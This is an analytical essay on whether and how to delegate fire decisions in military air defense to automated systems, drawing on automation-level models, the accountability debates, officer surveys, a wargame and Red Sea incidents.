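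The limit on target class may help less than it appears to in the table. The machine is more likely to fire at the harmless tracks that remain, because they look like missiles. If all 10 of its daily mistakes came from those 10 tracks, excluding the other 990 would prevent no mistakes, and the ratio in the last row would fall to about 2. Limits on place and time don't have this weakness if missile-like traffic is no more common inside the limits than outside.

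Partial delegation needs a reliable way for humans to take back control. Permission to fire automatically is safer if it expires by itself than if someone must remember to withdraw it, although it can expire during a raid. Taking back control also takes time, because an officer who has let the system run alone for ten minutes may not know which tracks it has engaged. It may be better for her to resume control of one sector or target class first. During an alert, any officer on watch could be allowed to suspend automatic fire, while only the commander could restore it. This rule favors caution, but a nervous officer might switch off the defense just before missiles arrive.

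### What the levels-of-automation literature adds

Human factors researchers have studied arrangements between manual and fully automatic control for decades. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish between gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting, and treat the degree of automation as a separate choice for each. A battery can therefore track aircraft fully automatically while a person decides whether to fire. They also stress that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. For example, a crew that no longer identifies aircraft may get worse at it.

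Van Tuijn and colleagues, at the Dutch research organization TNO, give names to the eight levels of a NASA scale and add a loop term to each. The middle column applies their descriptions to a missile battery.

| Level | What happens at the battery | Their loop term |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human | The crew does everything without automation | Human "is the loop" |
| 2. Operated | The crew does every step with software as a tool | In |
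| 3. Informed | The crew assigns each task and closely supervises the machine as it carries it out | In |
| 4. Task delegation | The machine proposes a shot and goes ahead if the crew doesn't choose in time | In |
| 5. Play delegation | The machine picks a prepared response, and the crew has a limited time to veto it | On |
| 6. Goal delegation | The machine acts, and the crew can intervene only after it has begun | On |
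| 7. Mission delegation with veto | The same, but the machine informs the crew only when the mission requires it | On |
| 8. Mission delegation | The crew sets the mission and can't intervene | Out |

Level 4 shows why a label is a poor guide to who decides. The researchers place the human "in the loop", but their "human-approved" setting lets the machine act once the officer explicitly approves or a visible countdown ends. If she is busy with another track when the countdown ends, the machine acts without her approval, so the Pentagon would class the battery as operator-supervised.

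Two naval experts who tried interfaces for levels 4 and 6 had no clear overall preference. Two others tried a mixed version, which gives software more freedom to gather and interpret data than to take critical actions. Four experts are too few to show that the mixed version works, and the researchers warn that having several modes can leave operators unsure who is in control. Such confusion contributed to the Patriot shootdown of a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003.

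De Greef and Arciszewski divide the work between the operator and the software track by track. Each keeps a separate picture of every track, so the software can offer advice or warn the operator when the two pictures differ. At higher levels of automation, the software either acts unless she vetoes it or handles the track entirely on its own. She might handle three unidentified aircraft herself while the software monitors thirty airliners.

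De Greef and Arciszewski also propose triggers for shifting work to the machine, such as a hostile missile coming within a set range without the crew engaging it. This would help a distracted crew, but they note that an operator may also be postponing a decision with far-reaching consequences. In that case, the machine would override the hesitation that makes human control valuable. With a "hold" button, the operator could signal that she has deliberately refused to fire and has not overlooked the track.

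Their other trigger is workload, which they estimate from the number and difficulty of the tracks, the operator's reaction times and the differences between the two pictures. The system returns work to the operator when things are quiet, since having too little to do also harms attention. In a simulator test with eight members of the Dutch navy, performance improved clearly when the system adapted. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, which also describes a test with eight naval officers, reports an overall efficiency effect of 60%, but that figure does not measure whether the officers made fewer wrong shots.

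High workload is a bad trigger for automatic fire, however. A sky full of airliners would overload the operator, but under the decision rule it is the worst time to let the system fire on its own. An enemy could also send decoys to force a switch to automatic fire. When the extra tracks are mostly harmless, the software should take over monitoring and sorting so the operator has more time for the decision to fire.

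In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) propose varying autonomy by phase, giving the system more freedom to classify data but requiring immediate human approval to choose and engage targets. They accept that this causes delay but argue that the delay allows better judgment. Their argument is convincing for a slow aircraft, but a ship facing 20 fast missiles would not have time to wait.

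### Who answers for the machine's mistake

Some philosophers object to delegation even when it would save lives. The best-known argument comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. In outline:

1. Using a weapon in war is acceptable only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for choices they neither controlled nor predicted.
3. Nor can the commander, if the machine really chooses its own targets.
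4. The machine can't answer for anything, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Therefore no one can answer for what it does, and using it is wrong.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who decided and why. He allows for individual accidents but objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to find anyone responsible. Critics can reply that ordinary warfare already has such cases. The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 followed its procedures, so it isn't obvious who deserved the blame. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls those who think nobody can close this gap in responsibility "fatalists" and those who think existing institutions can cope with it "deflationists".

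On the second premise, Sparrow accepts that programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but if they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to the people who chose to use it anyway. The remaining case is behavior that nobody foresaw because the system learned it.

Most of the dispute is about the commander. *The Start Button Problem (2025)* replies that she chose whether to activate the weapon, so she had control and can deserve blame. But blame also depends on what she could have known. If tests showed one false engagement in 10,000 tracks, she is responsible for accepting that risk where airliners were flying. If the manufacturer concealed a fault that made the true rate one in 100, she isn't responsible for the added risk. She is responsible for activating the weapon on the evidence she had or should have obtained, but she did not choose to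 shoot down a particular airliner.

Sparrow concedes much of this. If a weapon's autonomy only makes it sometimes unpredictable, he says, the officer who orders it to fire remains responsible, as with long-range artillery, whose shells may land off target. His argument is about machines with something like reasons of their own, such as one that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't control but who can't bear full responsibility for them.

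Phalanx is clearly on the artillery side of that line. A neural network that labels drones is harder to explain, but it has no aims of its own, and testers can estimate how often it makes mistakes. The argument doesn't show that today's automatic air defense is wrong. It does give commanders a reason to refuse a system whose error rate nobody has measured. Sparrow also points out that a human veto doesn't fully solve the problem if a pilot relies on an AI's label to decide whether to fire.

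In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke proposes dividing responsibility along the chain of command. The official who approved the weapon, the staff officer who set its altitude limit and the commander who switched it on could each be held responsible for part of the outcome. This fits air defense well because many people influence the decision to fire before a target appears. But each can also blame the others, so someone has to record who decided what.

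Criminal law may not hold a commander responsible in every case. States in the UN weapons talks have affirmed human responsibility and a responsible chain of command, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). But *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that a machine acting in seconds may produce no information that puts a commander on notice before the harm occurs. Proof that she knew the machine's documented capabilities may not be enough to show that she "should have known" what it would do, so prosecutors could struggle to convict her. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which the state would be liable instead. The families of passengers on an airliner the system shot down could then be compensated without proof that any one person committed a crime.

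### How blame distorts the choice

Commanders also know that someone will judge their decision afterwards. If the blame they expect doesn't match the real losses, it can push them toward delegating the decision to fire or against it.

On the ship with 20 missiles, delegation prevents 4 leakers and adds 0.02 false engagements. Suppose the captain expects the Navy to blame the enemy for a missile hit but to end his career if the automatic mode shoots down a friendly jet. If he fears a false engagement 500 times as much as a leaker, automatic fire looks more than twice as bad to him as manual control (0.02 × 500 = 10, against 4), so he keeps it off and more sailors die. Sparrow worries that punishing a commander for a machine's choices would be unfair. A captain who expects such punishment may also refuse a machine that would protect his crew.

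Commanders have an incentive to delegate too much when investigators treat a machine's mistake as a technical fault and a person's hesitation as a failure of nerve. In the sector with 2 missiles and 40 airliners, delegation prevents 0.4 leakers and adds 0.4 false engagements. Even if losing an airliner is ten times as bad as a missile hit, a commander who expects to escape most of the blame for the machine's errors has a selfish reason to switch it on. Because time passes between her authorization and the shot, she can also more easily say that she did not know what the machine would do.

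The philosopher Peter Asaro said that as systems become less predictable, "psychologically commanders feel less responsible" for what they do. His remarks, which are expert opinion, were published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Asaro also points out that manufacturers of civilian products fear lawsuits from the people they harm, while people wrongly targeted by a weapon have no real legal recourse. A weapons manufacturer therefore has less reason than a carmaker to prevent rare accidents, unless the military writes penalties into the contract.

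The operator with the veto faces a similar imbalance. If she stops a shot and the incoming missile hits, the log shows her decision, but if she lets a wrong shot go ahead, she can say she trusted an approved system. She may therefore stay silent even when she doubts the label.

Armed forces can reduce these distortions by judging commanders on what they knew when they chose the mode, and by investigating threats that get through under manual control as thoroughly as false engagements under automatic fire. A commander could also record her reasons before the attack, whichever mode she chooses. Annett and Giordano want a continuous archive of what the system did and what its operators entered, which would help investigators tell a reasonable risk from a careless one. Such records protect a careful officer only if her superiors accept that a good decision can lead to a mistaken shootdown.

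## How officers and officials have decided in practice and in experiments

Outsiders can't see how much the fear of blame sways a commander, so researchers have used games and surveys to ask experts and officers whether they would delegate the decision to fire. A few real decisions are also public.

### A wargame about ship defenses

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran a game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players had backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or universities. They acted as deputies to senior US officials and advised the president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan.

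In the scenario, Chinese militia boats crowd a US carrier group and fire light weapons at one of its helicopters, while Chinese fighters repeatedly lock their missile systems on to US ships. The crews are overworked, and the existing defenses can't respond quickly enough. The group's commander wants to switch on a new AI system that links the defenses of all the ships. It can fire by itself or leave the final decision to a person, but it is 25% to 30% more effective when it acts alone. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

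The researchers told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in tests, and others 95–99%. They also varied how well the crew was trained. Each team could then recommend any combination of seven orders:

- fire at nearby Chinese vessels with any weapon the commander thinks appropriate
- hold fire unless fired upon
- hold fire without the president's approval
- let the AI choose targets and fire
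- let the AI choose targets, but have a person decide whether to fire
- have people decide both
- hold fire at all costs

Neither the accuracy figure nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices. The paper compares the groups but doesn't report how many teams chose automatic fire, so it doesn't show whether experts favor or reject that option.

The result for accuracy is surprising because, over 300 assessments, the better system would make 3 to 15 mistakes and the worse one 45 to 90. One explanation is that 48 teams are too few to detect anything but a huge effect. If the teams were split evenly and half of one group chose automatic fire, about 87% of the other group would have had to choose it to give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each team also saw only one figure, with nothing to compare it to. And some teams may have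 thought that even 99% was too low with people aboard the boats.

In the second half of the game, the president has switched the system on, regardless of what each team advised. Three days later, a destroyer in the AI-enabled defense network opens fire on militia boats and causes heavy casualties. The teams then plan a response, and this time their choices did depend on whether China seemed to want to escalate.

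War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, published an argument that games are more realistic than surveys because players' decisions have consequences. That advantage hardly applies to the decision about automatic fire in this game, since the shooting happens regardless. In September 2026 the magazine also published a criticism that applies better to this game, that most games described as analytic use too few runs and controls to support firm conclusions.

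The sample has grown since an earlier version by Lamparth and colleagues, which covered 107 experts. According to the archive record, *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024), the game ran from August 2023 to November 2024.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a player's account of a similar game with the sides reversed, does report what the players decided. The player's team, acting as China's military leadership, learned that the system was 95% accurate in tests but untested in combat. After a tense discussion, they switched it on but required a human order before each shot. Despite this requirement, the system malfunctioned in the game and killed American soldiers. One team's decision is weak evidence of what most people would do, but it shows that players can be willing to use such a system without letting it decide when to fire.

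The game also differs from ordinary air defense in that the boats are slow and carry people, the two countries are not yet at war, and the players are planning for the coming week. They are deciding whether to authorize a mode, which is easier to do calmly than switching it on while a missile is in the air.

### What senior officers say they would trust

The most detailed survey of US officers on this subject is by Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Navy War Colleges, from which the military draws many of its future generals and admirals. *Trust but Verify*, his Modern War Institute summary of the results, reports more than 800 answers from nearly 100 officers.

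Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally strong opponent. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including how much control people kept, how precise the technology was and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The full results are in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026).

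| Change in the description | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| From shared human and machine control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From medium to high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| From strikes to protection (statistically weak) | +0.05 |
| From the fewest to the most civilian deaths | −0.31 |

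The officers trusted fully autonomous technology slightly less than technology under shared control, with average ratings of about 3.4 and 3.7 out of 5 on the original scale. If the effects simply add up, they would trust a fully autonomous system with maximum precision about as much as a moderately precise one under shared control. Civilian deaths mattered more than three times as much as autonomy.

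Those averages cover every use in the survey, including relaying messages. Full autonomy reduced trust more when the technology carried out strikes. One officer wanted precision above 95% for "strike systems without a human to hold accountable". That standard could be dangerously low for air defense. If a battery wrongly flags 5% of harmless tracks as threats, it will flag ten on a night with 200 harmless tracks.

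Unlike the teams in the wargame, the officers responded clearly to accuracy. The two results may be compatible, because the officers saw several levels of precision one after another, which makes a difference easier to notice, and 800 answers can reveal much smaller effects than 48 teams can. A commander who sees one test figure on a briefing slide is in the same position as the wargame teams, and might use that figure better if the staff also showed how the human crew or an older system had performed.

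Lushenko presents the 2026 article as evidence about AI used for strategic decisions, while his earlier summary is about trust in machines on the battlefield. The survey question described a technology that Army forces were using in a war, so it seems at least as natural to read the results as evidence about battlefield use. The question didn't mention air defense or a deadline of a few seconds. Lushenko also acknowledges that a survey doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that come with a crisis.

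In November 2023 Lushenko put similar questions to nearly 500 cadets training to become officers at US universities. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission. Their age or lack of experience might explain this, but the survey can't separate the two. He reports that senior British officers in another study weighed largely the same factors as the Americans.

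### Trust, approval and reliance

An officer can refuse to use a system she trusts, for instance because an airliner is passing, or use one she distrusts because she would otherwise be hit. Lushenko's survey measures something close to support for a technology, and the wargame measures willingness to authorize it, but neither measures what people do when the system prompts them to fire.

The West Point experiment on automation bias came closer to that because cadets had to accept or reject advice about particular aircraft, but they were not under fire.

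There is little evidence about how readily people rely on machines under fire. In a 2017 article that Modern War Institute describes, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that soldiers who help direct air strikes from the ground preferred crewed aircraft to drones when friendly troops were under fire. This seems to count against the assumption that danger makes people readier to rely on machines. However, the drones had human pilots on the ground, so the soldiers may have preferred a pilot who shares the danger. Some drone operators also disputed the findings.

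Kahn (2025) points out in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that even highly autonomous systems work as teams of people and machines. In practice, then, the choice is rarely between the two. A single trust score from a survey can't show whether an officer would let the machine track targets, fire at missiles or fire at aircraft.

### The Red Sea and the *Gravely*

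Navies don't publish how many hours their ships spend in automatic mode, so outsiders can't say how often captains choose it. Among the known cases, the *Stark* normally kept its Phalanx gun in manual mode in 1987, while the *Jarrett* had its gun in automatic in 1991.

We could in principle learn much more from the fighting in the Red Sea. From October 2023, the Houthis in Yemen attacked shipping with drones and missiles, and US warships spent more than a year shooting them down. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said in January 2025 that its ships had fired about 200 SM-2 and SM-6 missiles and 160 rounds from their five-inch guns. We can't tell from those totals who or what decided to fire. A person would have had time to decide for many of the targets, since a drone flying at 50 m/s takes ten minutes to cover 30 km.

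On January 30, 2024, the destroyer *Gravely* had far less time. A Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the ship before its Phalanx gun shot it down. US officials said warships had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. At 300 m/s, a missile covers eight miles in about 43 seconds and one mile in a little over five.

A sailor would have found it very hard to assess the target and approve the burst in those last five seconds, so the crew had probably switched the gun to automatic, or given it permission to fire, while the missile was still farther away. But officials did not disclose which mode the gun was in. The episode also does not show that the captain preferred automatic fire, because the missile had already passed through the area where the ship's longer-range weapons could have stopped it, and Phalanx may have been the only option left.

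People made serious mistakes in the same waters. In February 2024 the crew of the German frigate *Hessen* could not identify a drone, asked allies whether it was theirs, and then fired two missiles at it. The drone was an American Reaper, and both missiles missed. In December the *Gettysburg* shot down a US fighter. The *Hessen* incident doesn't support the case for automatic fire, though, because a machine that fired at every unidentified drone would have made the same mistake.

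Successful interceptions are weak evidence of what commanders think about delegating the decision to fire. To learn that, researchers would need to know when each ship changed modes and what its captain expected at the time.

### Why the services differ

The Navy and the Army both bought weapons that can fire automatically, but their crews came to use them differently. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the Navy's Aegis crews treat the rules they enter as their own decisions and keep launches blocked until they intend to fire, while the Army's Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust the machine.

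The services also bear different risks. Sailors die if a ship's defenses wrongly hold fire, whereas a missile battery that fires wrongly may kill pilots. The Air Force, which had its own aircraft overhead, was unsurprisingly the service that barred Patriots from firing without its permission in 2003. A commander's view of automatic fire probably depends partly on which mistake would kill the people under his command, although naval officers worry about friendly aircraft too, as the *Stark*'s captain did.

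The Air Force plans to fly drones alongside crewed fighters, so it now needs its own people to trust automation. One way it has approached this is by comparing AI with people directly. In a 2025 exercise near Las Vegas, teams from six companies and one from the Air Force watched human crews choose weapons for targets, then built software to help operators do it. Human-only teams then competed against the software, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* ("hallucinations" are false outputs that an AI model presents as fact). The targets had already been identified, so the exercise tested the choice of weapon, not the decision that something was hostile.

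### From "no authority" to building trust

Early in 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's office for defense against small drones told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". He said existing policy required a person to authorize the engagement at some point, and added that attacks by hundreds or thousands of drones might one day need faster decisions than a person could make. ASDNews published the Pentagon's account of his remarks as *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*.

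Pelini's statement was too strict as a description of overall Pentagon policy. The directive then in force, like the present one, did not require a human in the loop, and Phalanx already had its automatic mode. He may have meant the rules of engagement for drone defense, which can be tighter than the directive. His phrase "at some point" might also cover a commander who switches on an automatic mode, in which case he was ruling out much less than his first sentence suggests.

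By August 2025 Pelini's superior, General Sean Gainey, was listing what a drone defense must be able to do. Discussion had moved from whether the military had permission towards what would make a machine good enough.

By 2026, people at Air Force events were talking mainly about trust. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a September panel on drone defense, where Michael Hiatt described AI as a tool that begins with people in the loop and ends with them outside it. Hiatt is chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes a microwave weapon against drones, so he has a commercial interest in that outcome. In his example, an officer still pushes the button. He argued that an officer under attack worries less about the cost of each shot than about running out of interceptors, and must trust a new weapon enough to use it in their place.

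Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July that simulations and exercises would be the key to operators' trust in the drones planned to accompany fighter jets. Similarly, Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves.

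Neither Hiatt nor Kendall was speaking for the Air Force, so their remarks don't show that it has changed its policy. General Guetlein's plan to increase Golden Dome's automation as an attack speeds up is better evidence of official thinking, because he is a serving Space Force general. Compared with Pelini's position, the plan is a real change in what a senior officer will propose in public, but it is unclear from the plan who has agreed to it.

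### What seems to move the decision

The speed of the threat has the strongest support in practice as a reason to delegate, but almost none in the experiments, because the researchers didn't vary it. Every team in the wargame faced the same crisis, and the officers in Lushenko's study didn't have to respond to an incoming missile. The Patriot crews used automatic mode for a mission focused on ballistic missiles, and the *Gravely* had to fall back on a gun designed for the last few seconds before impact. Nobody can rule out that training or habit mattered more in either case, but it is hard to explain why these modes exist without the shortage of time.

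Experience can make people more or less willing to rely on automation. Drills taught Patriot crews to rely on the system, and the loss of the Tornado then made their commanders more cautious. Lushenko cites research in which people's trust in AI starts high and falls as they see errors. If that holds for air defense, crews may trust a system most just after delivery, before they have learned where it fails. Long experience with Phalanx, which runs on fixed rules, does not justify the same trust in a weapon that relies on a learned classifier.

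Officers trusted the technology more when it was regulated, and about as much whether the regulator was the United States or an international body. Officers who favored congressional approval also tended to report more trust, though Lushenko did not assign that view at random and the result is statistically weak. He suggests that approval from above may help shield commanders from blame. It may equally reassure them that someone has checked the weapon. The survey results don't show which motive applies, and the difference matters because an officer who mainly wants protection from blame may accept formal approval even if nobody has checked the weapon.

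Two studies offer little support for the argument, often made by officials, that the United States must automate because its rivals will. In Lushenko's survey, trust was about the same whether the other country using the technology was China, Russia or an ally. In the crisis games that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes, a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. The games were held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. Neither study examined budgets, which competition may still affect.

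### How far a hypothetical choice predicts a real one

None of these studies followed the same people from a questionnaire to a combat decision. Surveys probably understate how readily people would use automatic fire against a very fast attack, because an officer answering a survey can insist on human control without risking the loss of a ship to an incoming missile.

These studies may be a better guide to decisions that officials make at a desk. Someone who approves a weapon for development, or writes the rules for using it, reads a description, weighs accuracy against civilian risk and does not have to answer within seconds. Lushenko asked his officers to do something close to that. The wargame was also more like a meeting in Washington than a ship's control room.

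Military researchers could test the link between officers' survey answers and their behavior fairly cheaply by surveying them, putting them through a realistic simulator some months later, and recording when each one switches on automatic fire. About 85 officers would give an 80% chance of detecting a moderate link (a correlation of 0.3). The simulator should include quiet nights with airliners as well as missile attacks, because an officer who always delegates would look decisive during an attack but reckless on a quiet night.

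Records from real ships could provide even better evidence. If the Navy kept the targeting records that the Senate's draft bill would require, and also logged each change of mode, who ordered it and what was on the radar at the time, analysts could compare what captains say about automatic fire with what they do during routine operations.
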